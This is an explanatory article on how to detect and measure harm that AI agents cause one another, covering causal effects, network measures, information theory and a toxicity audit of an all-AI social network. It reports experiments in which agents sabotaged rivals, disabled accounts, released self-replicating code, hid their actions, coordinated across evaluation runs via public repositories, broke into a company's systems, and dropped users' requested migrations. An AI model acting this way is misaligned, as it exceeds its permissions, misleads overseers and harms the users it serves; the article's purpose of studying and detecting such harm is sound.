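# Detecting harm that AI agents cause to one another: measuring direct and indirect influence

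## How one AI agent can harm another

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a task, such as sending messages, running code or editing files. When several agents share a codebase, a job queue or a set of accounts, one can damage another's work, resources or judgement. The damage may be immediate, as when an agent deletes a file that another needs. It may also be delayed and pass through several agents, as when one puts a wrong number in a shared document, a second repeats it, and a third acts on it a day later. To detect such harm, an investigator has to establish that one agent did worse than it otherwise would have and that another agent caused this. Researchers disagree about how to measure the loss and the other agent's part in it.

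### Three copies of one model, three conflicting tasks

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, deliberately produced an obvious case of such harm in an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The researchers gave each of three copies of one Claude model its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and put a Python backend, the server side of an application, on a fourth. Each copy had to migrate the backend to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

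The agents came into conflict whichever model they ran on. They soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping competing processes, and released self-replicating malicious code. Some also tried to hide what they had done, which is a problem for any detection method that relies on an agent's own account of its actions.

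Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one refused to go on, and by truce when all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but quick settlements were not always friendly. Truces did not become steadily more common as models became more capable. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces on Anthropic's chart.

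The truce category needs some care because it includes some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first ended the conflict by force, then undid what it had done. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one of these, the Rust agent had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and the two losers gave up the migrations their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog commentary on the experiment, centers on the complaint that the agents made peace and two of the three users got nothing.

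The same commentary points out that the researchers themselves assigned the contradictory tasks and granted administrator rights, and that these two conditions rarely coincide in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the design, but describes no particular case. The 98% therefore describes how Mythos 5 behaves once such a conflict exists, not how often conflicts arise. A more important gap for measurement is that Anthropic reports no comparison episodes in which one agent attempted the migration alone. Without knowing how many migrations would have succeeded in the rivals' absence, nobody can work out from the outcome counts how many the rivals prevented.

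### What counts as influence and what counts as harm

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" more narrowly than it is used above. They reserve it for a language model inside software that lets the model plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat, though they grant that chess engines and self-driving cars also run such loops. The wider sense is more useful for measurement because some of the methods come from work on much simpler learning systems. In either sense, agents can affect each other through this loop. When one agent changes the environment, another may observe the change and choose a different next action, which makes its behaviour depend on the first agent's.

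The three Claude copies, the backend they fought over and the accounts they used formed a multi-agent network. Such a network consists of agents and the channels and shared objects through which one can affect another. A shared object is anything that more than one agent can read or alter, such as a file, a memory store, a queue or a server. The backend was the most important shared object in the migration experiment because the agents began with no agreed way of talking to one another.

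Influence is any change in one agent's behaviour, state or results that is due to another agent. It is often beneficial. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and share their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently found 21. That gap exaggerates the benefit of sharing, because the group used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and found roughly half of its flaws outside the directories the researchers had pointed the independent agents to. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Even beneficial influence is easy to misjudge when the conditions being compared differ in more than the presence of other agents.

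Harm is influence that leaves an agent or object worse off than in a stated baseline, the situation used for comparison. The Go agent that conceded the contest did worse than it might have done alone, but perhaps better than it would have done in an endless fight. Whether it was harmed can therefore depend on the choice of baseline.

Harm here means functional harm, such as a failed task, the loss of access that an agent needs, or corrupted data. Whether an AI system can be harmed in the moral sense, so that something goes badly for the system itself and somebody ought to care, is a separate question that failure rates cannot answer. Describing an agent's behaviour as "sabotage" or a "truce" also doesn't settle whether the agent deserves blame. Reid and colleagues use words such as "negotiate" and "collude" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, and explicitly do not imply human-like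 understanding, intent or moral agency. That seems the right policy for a measurement, because one can count the processes that an agent stopped without knowing what, if anything, the agent experienced.

Agents can also harm one another without having opposed goals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The migration experiment is a case of conflict. Their third category is collusion, in which agents cooperate in settings where people do not want them to, such as markets. Collusion often benefits the agents involved and harms somebody else, so measuring only how the agents fare will miss it. Hammond and colleagues also criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, because errors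 that are acceptable in one system may compound in a network of them. Finding no problems when testing each agent alone is therefore weak evidence that a group of them will do no damage.

The total effect of an agent's action is the whole change in an outcome when that action changes and everything else responds. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through a named intermediary, usually another agent, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through other agents or shared objects. When a Claude copy stopped a rival's process, the effect on that process was direct. When a copy changed the backend and a rival then spent an hour repairing it, the lost hour was an indirect effect. These labels depend on which intermediary is named, so calling an effect "direct" is not very informative without naming the intermediary.

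### Channels

The most obvious way for one agent to harm another is through messages. Anthropic tested the effect of false messages by giving a listener agent ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The listener had no warning that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing task held near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. The same lies did very different amounts of damage to different listeners, so harm should be measured for each pair of sender and receiver rather than for the sender alone.

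Agents can affect one another through shared files and shared memory without ever exchanging a message. When engineers at Anthropic set parallel agents to work on compiling the Linux kernel, each agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. The agents were all working toward the same result, so a search for hostile behaviour would have found none. Stored data can also outlast the agent that wrote it. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the UK's AI Security Institute reported instances of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. An investigator who examined only one of those runs would have missed part of the interaction.

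Agents can also harm one another by using up a resource they share. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other means of coordinating, the agents flooded the system with up to 30 automatic requests per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. This kind of harm doesn't require any agent to address another or touch another's files. It is also hard to attribute to a single agent, because the queue might well have stayed blocked without any one of them.

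Permissions work differently because they determine what an agent can do later. An agent that loses its login loses no work immediately, and it may lose nothing if it never needs the account again. But if it needs the account to save its results, say, an hour later, the whole task can fail then, long after the act that caused the failure. In the migration experiment, episodes ended by force when one agent revoked its rivals' access and took sole control of the backend.

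The last channel is belief, since an agent may keep its files, bandwidth and access and still choose badly because of what other agents have led it to accept. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or property buying. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the choice. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Not all of that gap is harm from peers, because the single agent started with more information than any group member. Some of the gap arose because agents never shared what they alone knew, and some because they did not press it once a consensus had formed.

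Agents can persuade one another by what they do as well as by what they say. Anderson describes an attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its recorded reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson takes this as a sign that the swarm made its members behave worse, but is cautious about how much, because agents were unlikely to find the group's message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat on their task. The peers may have supplied an excuse for something the agent would have done anyway.

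### Watching and intervening

Anderson's doubt arises whenever an investigator can only observe. Two agents may behave alike because one influenced the other, or because something else shaped both. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, the same surrounding software and a similar context tend to take the same action, even when they have many to choose from. An unusual name shared by several such agents is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it would be among human colleagues.

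Intervention means setting an agent's action or output from outside and observing what follows. In the experiment with the lying scout, the researchers fixed how often the scout lied, tried several rates, and recorded the listener's accuracy at each. The listener had no part in choosing the rate, so a fall in accuracy as the rate went up was due to the lies. The migration experiment was only partly an intervention, because Anthropic assigned the agents' goals and from then on only watched. Its results are good evidence that contradictory goals among these models lead to sabotage, but much weaker evidence of how much any one act of sabotage harmed its target.

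### A network of three agents

An invented example makes the definitions precise. Agent A writes a stock figure to a shared file. Agent B reads the figure and writes a summary. Agent C reads both the figure and the summary and places an order, which either succeeds or fails.

B mostly passes A's errors on. If A's figure is wrong, B's summary is wrong with probability 0.8; one time in five B notices that something is off and corrects it. If A's figure is right, B still gets the summary wrong with probability 0.1. The probability that C fails depends on what it reads:

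| A's figure | B's summary | Probability that C's order fails |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.05 |
| wrong | right | 0.25 |
| right | wrong | 0.45 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.85 |

When only one of them is wrong, the figure and the summary disagree, and C may notice. When both are wrong, nothing C sees reveals the error. A's error alone adds 0.20 to C's failure rate of 0.05, and B's alone adds 0.40. Together they add 0.80, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

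Suppose now that someone sets A's figure to a wrong value and lets B and C respond as they normally would. B's summary is wrong in 80% of such runs and right in the other 20%, so C's failure rate is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.68 + 0.05 = 0.73.

If the same person sets A's figure to the right value, B's summary is wrong in 10% of runs, and C's failure rate is

0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09.

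C fails in about 73 of every 100 runs when A's figure is wrong and about 9 of every 100 when it is right, so the total effect of A's error on C is 0.73 − 0.09 = 0.64. With B as the intermediary, the direct effect is the part that reaches C when it reads A's figure itself, and the indirect effect is the part that reaches C through B's summary. Because the errors in the figure and the summary reinforce each other, the 0.64 can be divided between the two effects in more than one way.

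The calculation assumes that nothing outside the network disturbs both A and C. If a faulty supplier feed sometimes gave A a wrong figure and also blocked C's orders, C would fail more often in runs where A was wrong, partly because of the feed. Someone comparing failure rates in the logs would then find a gap larger than 0.64 and attribute too much of it to A.

The total effect also doesn't measure how often A errs. If A's figure is wrong in 5% of runs, C fails in 0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.122 of all runs. Runs in which A was wrong contribute only 0.0365 of that 0.122, so an investigator working backwards from a failed order would find a wrong figure from A about 30% of the time, even though A's error makes failure roughly eight times as likely. The damage an error does is therefore a different quantity from the probability that it caused a given failure, and a method that estimates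 one well may estimate the other poorly.

In a real network the investigator doesn't know these probabilities, and there are three main views on how to proceed without them. Some investigators work from connections and traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, memory accesses and outputs in one run. These investigators would start from the fact that C opened A's file and B's summary before it placed the order. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, instead measure how far A's choices can raise or lower C's expected return, the reward C can expect over time. Others trust only a replay, in which they rerun the recorded episode with A's figure corrected and check whether C's order still fails.

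## Inferring influence from connections and logs

An investigator who works from connections and logs studies what the agents could reach and what they did, without intervening. This approach has strong practical advantages. Reading a permission table or a message log takes little effort compared with running the agents again, and the agents can carry on with their ordinary work. The investigator also doesn't need copies of the agents, which can be hard to get when they belong to several companies or a developer has withdrawn the model. The method adds no new harm, whereas testing whether a wrong stock figure makes C's order fail requires giving C a wrong figure.

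For some systems, connections and logs are almost the only way to study influence. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) examined 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network made up entirely of AI agents. More than 30,000 people had created these agents, so it would be unrealistic to reassemble them for a rerun.

### Who can reach whom

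The simplest approach ignores behaviour and looks only at the network. Draw each agent as a point, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send the second a message or write something that the second reads. Betweenness centrality then measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between other agents. For an agent v,

betweenness(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st,

where the sum runs over all pairs of other agents s and t, σ_st is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. Eigenvector centrality instead scores an agent by the scores of its neighbours:

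x_v = (1/λ) Σ a_uv x_u,

where a_uv is 1 if u has a link to v and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. An agent with only two links can score highly if both lead to well-connected agents.

Neither measure is useful on the stock network from the previous section, where A's figure goes to B and C, and B's summary goes to C. B could only be an intermediary between A and C, and the shortest route between them is direct. B's betweenness is therefore zero, although a wrong summary from B adds 0.40 to C's failure rate even when A's figure is right. The formula for eigenvector centrality breaks down because the arrows form no loops, which makes λ zero. Ignoring the arrows' direction doesn't help, because the three agents then form a triangle and all get the same score. People normally apply these measures to larger networks, but the problem remains there because centrality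 depends only on the routes, not on what the agents do with the material that travels along them.

A network's shape has some effect on how harm spreads. In NetSafe, a 2024 study of language-model networks under attack, researchers planted attacking agents and found that false or harmful content spread more easily through highly connected networks, while networks whose agents were further from the attackers were safer. The models are now old, so the size of these effects has probably changed. This evidence also comes from intervening in the networks rather than only observing their structure. CAIR, a method that ranks agents by changing their outputs, relies on intervention too, and its developers compared its rankings with those from centrality.

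Permissions contain more detail than bare links. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses them to build an "agent influence graph". It places a company's resources on a tree, with the company at the root, divisions and teams on the branches, and individual files and queues at the ends. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1) times a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. Resources in different divisions are therefore much further apart than resources in one team's folder.

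Two agents "meet" if one can write a resource that the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message link as two-way, because an agent that receives a task may send back a malicious instruction along with the result. For agents that meet through a resource, the "influence potential" is the greatest distance between anything one can write and anything the other can read. The graph has an arrow only where the potential reaches a threshold that the company's security staff choose.

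In Parisel's invented company, one agent can write to a rate feed in the finance division, and another can read a signing key in engineering. They meet at a shared queue, and their potential is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, exactly the threshold. Elsewhere, an agent writes its release decisions to a queue read by the agent that requested the release. Parisel calls this meeting genuine, but its potential is only about 0.014, so the graph has no arrow for it.

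Suppose A's figure and B's summary are in the same folder at depth three of such a tree. The potential from A to B is zero, because A writes the same file that B reads, and the distance from a file to itself is zero. The potentials from A to C and from B to C are at most 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. At Parisel's threshold, the graph would have no arrows, although A's error raises C's failure rate by 0.64. This is consistent with the theory's purpose, which is to find agents whose combined permissions cross boundaries that a company wants to keep. Parisel describes the potential as a "configuration-risk metric" and not as evidence that any data flowed or that any agent acted, so an investigator would be misusing the graph by treating it as a map of actual influence.

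The connections between agents are much more useful for ruling influence out than for establishing it. If there is no route from one agent to another, the first didn't harm the second. But it is hard to know whether the list of routes is complete. The agents that flooded a job queue in Anthropic's experiment interfered with one another by using up bandwidth, and a graph of which agents read what others write could easily leave that out. Official links also don't always reflect actual contact. Coppolillo and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether Chirper agents followed other agents and whether they interacted with those agents' posts.

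### Measuring dependence

The alternative is to look for statistical dependence in what the agents did. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one fair coin toss. The result is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. Mutual information therefore detects any kind of relationship, including those that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses because they don't follow a straight line.

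In the stock network, let X be whether A's figure is wrong and Y be whether C's order fails. If A is wrong in 5% of runs, the mutual information between X and Y is about 0.08 bits. If A were wrong in half of all runs, it would be about 0.34 bits, even though each error would do the same damage. Mutual information also has no sign, so a peer whose messages halve an agent's failure rate can produce as large a value as one whose messages double it. A high value may therefore justify a closer look, but it doesn't by itself measure harm.

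Conditional mutual information is the dependence that remains between X and Y once a third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ].

Transfer entropy applies this to sequences. In its simplest form,

T(X → Y) = I(Y_{t+1}; X_t | Y_t),

which is how much X's present state helps to predict Y's next state, beyond what Y's own present state already reveals. Longer versions use more of both histories. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describe transfer entropy as a non-linear extension of Granger causality, an older statistical test of whether one series helps to forecast another.

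It is easy to construct cases in which these quantities are badly wrong about influence. Let A and B both copy a feed that delivers one fair random bit at each step. Their outputs are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, so

I(A; B) = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

That is the most information two binary outputs can share. Yet neither agent affects the other, and switching A off would not change B's output.

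Now let A and B produce independent fair bits, and let C output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The four possible combinations are equally likely:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing either A's or B's bit always changes C's bit. But C's bit is 1 half the time whatever A's bit is, so the mutual information between A and C is 0 bits. It is also 0 bits between B and C and between A and B. An investigator who compared the agents two at a time would therefore conclude that none of them affected another. The dependence of C on A appears only when the investigator conditions on B, which gives I(A; C | B) = 1 bit.

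Agents rarely compute an exclusive-or in their work, but their choices can easily combine in a similar way. Suppose two agents each pick one of two data formats, and a third agent's import fails whenever the formats differ. The mismatch causes the failures, so neither agent's choice alone predicts them.

### Detection methods from robotics and games

Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration*, dealt with both problems in simulated machines. In their method, each system records its own settings and reward, collects the other systems' settings, and estimates how strongly its reward depends on each of them. It then compares these estimates with the estimate for an imaginary system that picks its settings at random and affects nothing. Because the method uses rewards and not just actions, it comes closer than most to measuring harm.

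The researchers tested the method on two robots that could move a heavy box only if both pushed. With nearly every measure of dependence, 40 steps were enough to tell the real partner from the imaginary one in all 100 runs. They then gave the robots a two-man saw, which moves only when one robot pushes and the other pulls. This is close to the exclusive-or case, and the same method found the real partner in only 30% to 50% of runs. When the researchers conditioned on the robot's own setting, detection was almost perfect after 30 steps.

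Each additional variable to condition on multiplies the number of groups the data must be split into. In a simulation with three cameras, Rudolph and colleagues had to split the data on five other settings, which made 2⁵ = 32 groups even with only two ranges per setting. For an AI agent with a long prompt and dozens of tools, one might need to hold far more than five things constant.

Common causes were harder to handle. In one example, two systems switch between two settings at the same moments, and one of them earns 0.5 in one setting and 0.8 in the other. The other system's setting then predicts this reward perfectly without affecting it. The researchers avoided the problem by having the systems act at random. When they let the cameras learn, and so act less randomly over time, detection of one camera's horizontal angle remained reliable as long as more than about 66% of actions were random.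 Below that level, some measures found the right camera in only about 80% of runs, and detection of the zoom setting became unreliable.

Random actions are effectively interventions, because an action chosen at random has no common cause with the outcome. This makes the method less observational than it first appears. Few operators would let a working agent act at random two-thirds of the time.

Seitzer and colleagues deal with another complication, which is that influence comes and goes. A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough. For each situation s, they therefore measure

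C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s),

where A is the arm's action and S′_j is the next state of object j. To estimate this, they train a neural network to predict the object's next state from the current situation and the action. They then feed the network many random actions and measure how much its predictions differ. If the predictions are all the same, the arm has no influence in that situation.

In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the measure scored 0.97 at distinguishing situations with influence from those without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Checking only whether the arm was touching the object scored 0.79. Touch is like a link in a network, so this is some evidence that connections are a crude substitute for influence. The researchers had to approximate the correct answers from how far the arm could move in one step, so the 0.97 is somewhat less certain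 than it appears.

The measure applies to situations, not to individual actions. If the arm is next to an object and moves away, it still counts as having influence, because a different action would have moved the object. In the migration experiment, such a measure would give a high score to any of the three Claude copies that could lock a rival's account, whether or not it did. That may be what a security team wants to know, but it doesn't identify which copy did the damage. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye et al., 2023) has the same limitation, although it extends the measure from objects to other agents by using one agent's action and another agent's next state.

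Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do score individual actions. For an agent k, they compute

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j) ].

The first distribution gives the probability of each action by another agent j, given what k did. The second averages over the actions k might have taken instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Its average over many steps is the mutual information between the agents' actions.

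In the stock network, B's summary is wrong in 13.5% of runs overall and in 80% of the runs where A's figure is wrong. The divergence is about 1.63 bits in those runs and 0.008 bits in runs where A's figure is right. The score therefore identifies the runs in which A had a real effect on B, which an average over all runs can't do.

Jaques and colleagues added the score to the game's own reward during training. In two games where agents share a limited supply of apples, groups trained this way collected more in total. In one of them, an influential agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that there were apples outside their view.

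Computing the score requires knowing what j would have done if k had acted differently. The researchers took this from j's own policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) or from a trained model of j, and a log contains neither. They concede that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that messages don't have this problem, because a listener trained only on its own reward will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. That seems right for a listener with long experience of the same speakers. But that learning doesn't protect a language-model agent that meets a liar for the first time, and in Anthropic's test with the lying scout, the Sonnet listeners kept being misled.

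Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to tell helpful influence from harmful influence without seeing any rewards. Their idea is that an agent usually helps a teammate by making it more certain of what to do. They define certainty as

log |A_j| − H(A_j),

where |A_j| is the number of actions open to agent j and H is entropy, which is highest when j is equally likely to choose any of them. Although the agents act simultaneously, the method applies their actions one at a time in a random order and records how each one changes the certainty of the agents whose actions are still to come. An agent's average effect over many orders and time steps is its Intended Cooperation Value.

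This worked fairly well in a cooperative foraging game. When one agent moved into position below an apple, its teammates became more certain of where to go, and their expected reward rose too. It worked much less well in a game of tag. As predators approached, the prey became more certain of what to do, presumably because fleeing was the only sensible option, but their expected reward didn't rise in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that increased certainty may reflect either a good or a bad contribution. This is a serious weakness for detecting harm, because an agent under attack may have very few sensible options left. The method also requires access to the agents' policies and assumes the full state of the game is visible, so it can't run on logs alone.

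### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

The Chirper audit is a better test of what logs can do, since the researchers had no control over the agents. A person creates a Chirper agent by describing its personality and interests, and from then on the agent posts, comments, likes and follows by itself. Coppolillo and colleagues kept the English-language material, about 8 million texts, scored each text for toxicity with an automatic classifier, and counted the top 10% as toxic. That may be a broad definition, because *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an earlier study of Chirper, found that over 97% of content scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coppolillo and colleagues report that their findings don't change if they use 0.5 as the cut-off.

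The researchers couldn't see which posts an agent had read, so they counted it as exposed only to the posts it commented on. An agent that read fifty insults and commented on none of them would count as unexposed.

Agents were more likely to write toxic replies after toxic posts than after other posts. But the number of toxic replies an agent wrote correlated almost equally with the number of toxic posts (0.749) and non-toxic posts (0.745) it had answered. Both correlations probably reflect mainly how active an agent was, because agents that comment more write more replies of every kind.

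The probability that an agent had written a toxic reply also rose with the number of posts it had answered, and reached 1 at about 150. The researchers interpret this as an effect of repeated exposure. But an agent that wrote a toxic reply 10% of the time, regardless of what it read, would produce the same kind of curve. Its probability of having written at least one toxic reply would be 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88 after 20 posts and over 0.99 after 50. The better evidence for influence is that the curve was significantly higher for toxic posts than for non-toxic ones. Among toxic posts, the degree of toxicity seems to have mattered little, as the researchers found no significant difference between moderately and highly toxic posts.

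The audit uses two metrics to separate toxic reactions from spontaneous toxicity. The Influence-Driven Toxic Response Rate (ITRR) is the share of toxic posts to which an agent gave a toxic reply. The Spontaneous Toxic Response Rate (STRR) is the share of an agent's toxic replies that answered non-toxic posts. The two metrics correlated at −0.814 across agents, and the researchers conclude that agents that react strongly to toxicity tend to produce less of it unprovoked.

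Part of this correlation is built into the definitions. Consider two invented agents that each answer ten toxic and ten non-toxic posts:

| | Toxic replies to toxic posts | Toxic replies to non-toxic posts | ITRR | STRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both agents are equally toxic when nobody provokes them, but Agent 2 has a much lower "spontaneous" rate because its toxic replies to provocation make the denominator larger. It would be more informative to compare an agent's rate of toxicity after toxic posts with its rate after other posts. These rates are 0.2 and 0.2 for Agent 1, which doesn't react to toxic posts, and 0.8 and 0.2 for Agent 2, which reacts strongly.

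The audit's most useful result may be that standard classifiers predicted with about 87% accuracy whether an agent ever wrote a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time. A platform could use this count as an early warning without access to the models. But the count also rises with an agent's activity, so the prediction could work even if toxic posts had little effect on agents. The count may still be enough for a moderator deciding which agents to watch, but an investigator would need more evidence to show that the posts caused the toxic replies.

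The researchers also had a language model read the agents' personality descriptions, and found that about 68% of the agents that had written toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic. They take this as evidence that exposure plays a role. But a description can make an agent toxic without explicitly telling it to be. An agent described as a hot-tempered sports fan might both seek out quarrels and write insults. The researchers also didn't measure whether the agents that received toxic replies did worse at anything afterwards, so the audit is evidence about influence, not functional harm.

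### Agreement without contact

This problem also arises in studies of human groups. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group may behave alike: they respond to one another's behaviour, they respond to one another's background, or they have similar characteristics and circumstances. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argued in 2011 that observational data from a social network generally can't separate influence from people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves when an unrecorded trait affects both the ties and the behaviour.

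Selective contact of this kind may be weaker among Chirper agents than among people. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) compared Chirper with human networks and found less separation between toxic and non-toxic accounts. The audit's results are therefore somewhat less likely to be due entirely to toxic agents seeking each other out, but they still could be, since agents in the audit chose which posts to answer.

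Influence is probably harder to infer among AI agents than among people, because agents can share a model and people have no equivalent. Two models wrote about 83% of the content in the Chirper data. If both models tend to respond to certain subjects with crude jokes, a crude reply to a crude post may be due more to the model and the subject than to the post's influence.

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop", which looks distinctive enough to suggest copying. A detector that treated a matching name as a sign of contact would have flagged 153 of the 435 possible pairs of agents. The agents may well have chosen the same name because they are similar, but they also shared a forum and code repository, and Anthropic doesn't say that it ruled out copying.

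A more convincing case comes from a writing workshop in which Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without guidance on subject matter. Several agents, across several separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in the same run might have copied one another, but it is hard to see how they could have copied from a different run.

### Time order, conditioning and random exposure

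Time order can rule out some candidates, since an agent can't have copied something that didn't exist yet, but it can't rule out common causes. Suppose that A and B copy the same random feed as before, but B reads each bit one step later than A. A's output now predicts B's next output perfectly, and B's own past is no help, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and zero from B to A. This analysis would indicate a strong, one-way influence between two agents that have no effect on each other. On Chirper, every reply came after the post it answered, so time order couldn't show whether the post had caused the reply's tone.

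Conditioning is more powerful if the investigator knows what to condition on. Once the feed's value is known, the two copying agents correctly share 0 bits. Conditioning may be easier with AI agents than with people, because an operator can record the model version, the prompt and everything the agent read, while nobody can record a person's upbringing that fully. An investigator could compare Chirper agents that had the same model and similar descriptions but answered different posts. Coppolillo and colleagues used the descriptions only to count how many asked for toxicity. They warn that some toxicity that looks spontaneous may stem from earlier posts that the data don't show.

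Conditioning on an outcome that two independent variables both affect can make them dependent. In the exclusive-or network, A and B are independent, but among the runs in which C outputs 1, their bits always differ, so within that group they share 1 bit of information. Incident reviews can easily mistake this dependence for influence because they usually start from the runs that went wrong. If an investigator reads only the logs of failed orders, two unrelated agents whose choices jointly determine failure can look as though they were responding to each other.

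The most reliable remedy is to randomise what agents are exposed to. If Chirper chose at random whether to show an agent a toxic or a non-toxic post, the agent's personality could no longer determine its exposure, and a difference between the two groups' later replies would be due to the posts. The analysis would have to include every agent that was shown a post, even those that ignored it, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection. Agents also pass on what they read, which makes randomised experiments on networks harder to interpret than experiments on isolated agents.

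Randomising some of the agents' exposures means no longer leaving the system alone, but the intervention can be small. A scheduler could randomise which of two equally suitable agents gets a task, or the order in which an agent sees two reports, without making any agent's work noticeably worse. Logs from such a system would support much stronger conclusions than the same volume of logs from a system with no randomisation.

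## Measuring what an agent can do to another's expected return

An agent can change what another agent does without making it better or worse off. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents in a maze with three side rooms, only one of which held a reward. The agents could open doors for each other by standing on switches, and during training they earned a bonus for influencing their partner. A bonus based on mutual information was still about the same for all three doors after 7,400 training updates, while one based on the partner's expected reward eventually singled out the door to the room with the reward.

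The second bonus reflects a common view in reinforcement learning that influence matters only so far as it changes how well another agent does. Measuring influence this way comes closer to measuring harm. But the most fully developed measure of this kind shows how much one agent could change another's return, not whether it made the other worse off.

### Expected return and independence

*Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner, 2024) starts from a multi-agent Markov decision process, a model of several agents in an environment that moves from one state to another. At each step, every agent sees the state and chooses an action according to its policy. The state and the combined actions determine each agent's expected reward and the probability of each possible next state.

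For an agent j, the individual state-action function Q is

Q_j(s, a) = Σ_t E[ r_j,t+1 − J_j | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ],

where r_j is j's reward, J_j is its long-run average reward per step, and the sum runs over all steps from the present onwards. Q_j(s, a) is therefore how much more or less than usual j can expect to earn if the agents take the combined actions a in state s and then go back to their normal policies.

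Agent i has no influence on j if no action of i ever changes j's Q. In symbols,

Q_j(s, a_−i, a_i) = Q_j(s, a_−i, â_i)

for every state s, every combination a_−i of the other agents' actions, and any two actions a_i and â_i that i could take.

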